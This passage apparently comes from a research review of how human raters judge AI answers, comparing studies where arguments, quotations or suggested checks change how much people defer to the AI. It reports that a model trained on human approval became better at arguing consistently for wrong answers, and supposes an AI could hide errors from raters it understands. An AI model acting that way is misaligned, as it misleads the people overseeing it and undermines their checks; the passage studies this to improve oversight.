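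Longer conversations were correlated with more mistakes, but harder questions probably lead to both, so the correlation doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. The pattern was also absent from the other task, which used long stories that people had no time to read in full. People couldn't have known the answers there without help, so prior knowledge can't explain why they did well.

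The advantage disappeared in a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer by themselves. The 192 participants talked to GPT-3.5, which was right about 75% of the questions when asked directly. Those who only talked to it got 69% right, while those who first read a short argument for each of the two answers got 73% right.

The small difference between the two groups was not significant, but reading both arguments made people defer less to the AI. Someone who started out undecided and moved by the average amount would end up about 83% confident in the AI's answer after a conversation alone, and about 74% after also reading both arguments. People who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, and did not seem to be less accurate on the questions it got right. This comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

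They also read the 72 conversations in which someone got the answer right although the AI had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the person had caught it in a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions may stop working on models trained on human approval, because the one Wen and colleagues trained this way became better at arguing consistently for wrong answers.

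### Help that leaves the judge able to check

The best way to tell useful help from an invitation to defer is to look separately at the questions the AI got wrong. The studies of human raters report this in different ways:

| What the rater saw | Study | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers with short reasons | Shi and colleagues | 7.3 points better | 16.1 points worse |
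| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | Better | No worse |
| Arguments for both answers, then a conversation | *Confirmation bias*, preliminary experiment | No clear loss | Better |
| The AI's answer and a list of things to check | *Confirmation bias*, main experiment | Moved less towards the AI's answer | No difference |

The rows have different baselines, because the first two compare help with no help, while the last two compare extra help with the AI's answer or conversation alone. The first row is also observational. Still, the pattern is fairly easy to explain. Reasons give a rater something to agree with, and a non-expert usually can't test them independently. A quotation or an argument for the other answer gives the rater a reason to doubt the AI, even if the AI never expresses doubt.

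Suggested checks only work if the rater can carry them out and would recognise a bad result, so they don't always belong with the quotations. A bug report that gives a programmer an input to try meets both conditions. Suggesting that a layperson check whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay may meet neither. The layperson might do some reading, find nothing wrong, and trust the AI more than before.

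An AI that knows what a rater can test could choose a more helpful objection or hide an error more effectively. The studies with human raters don't show which use would become more common after training on the raters' verdicts, because none of them trained the assistant that way. Kirchner and colleagues came closest to testing both uses at once, but they needed known answers to reward one and penalise the other.
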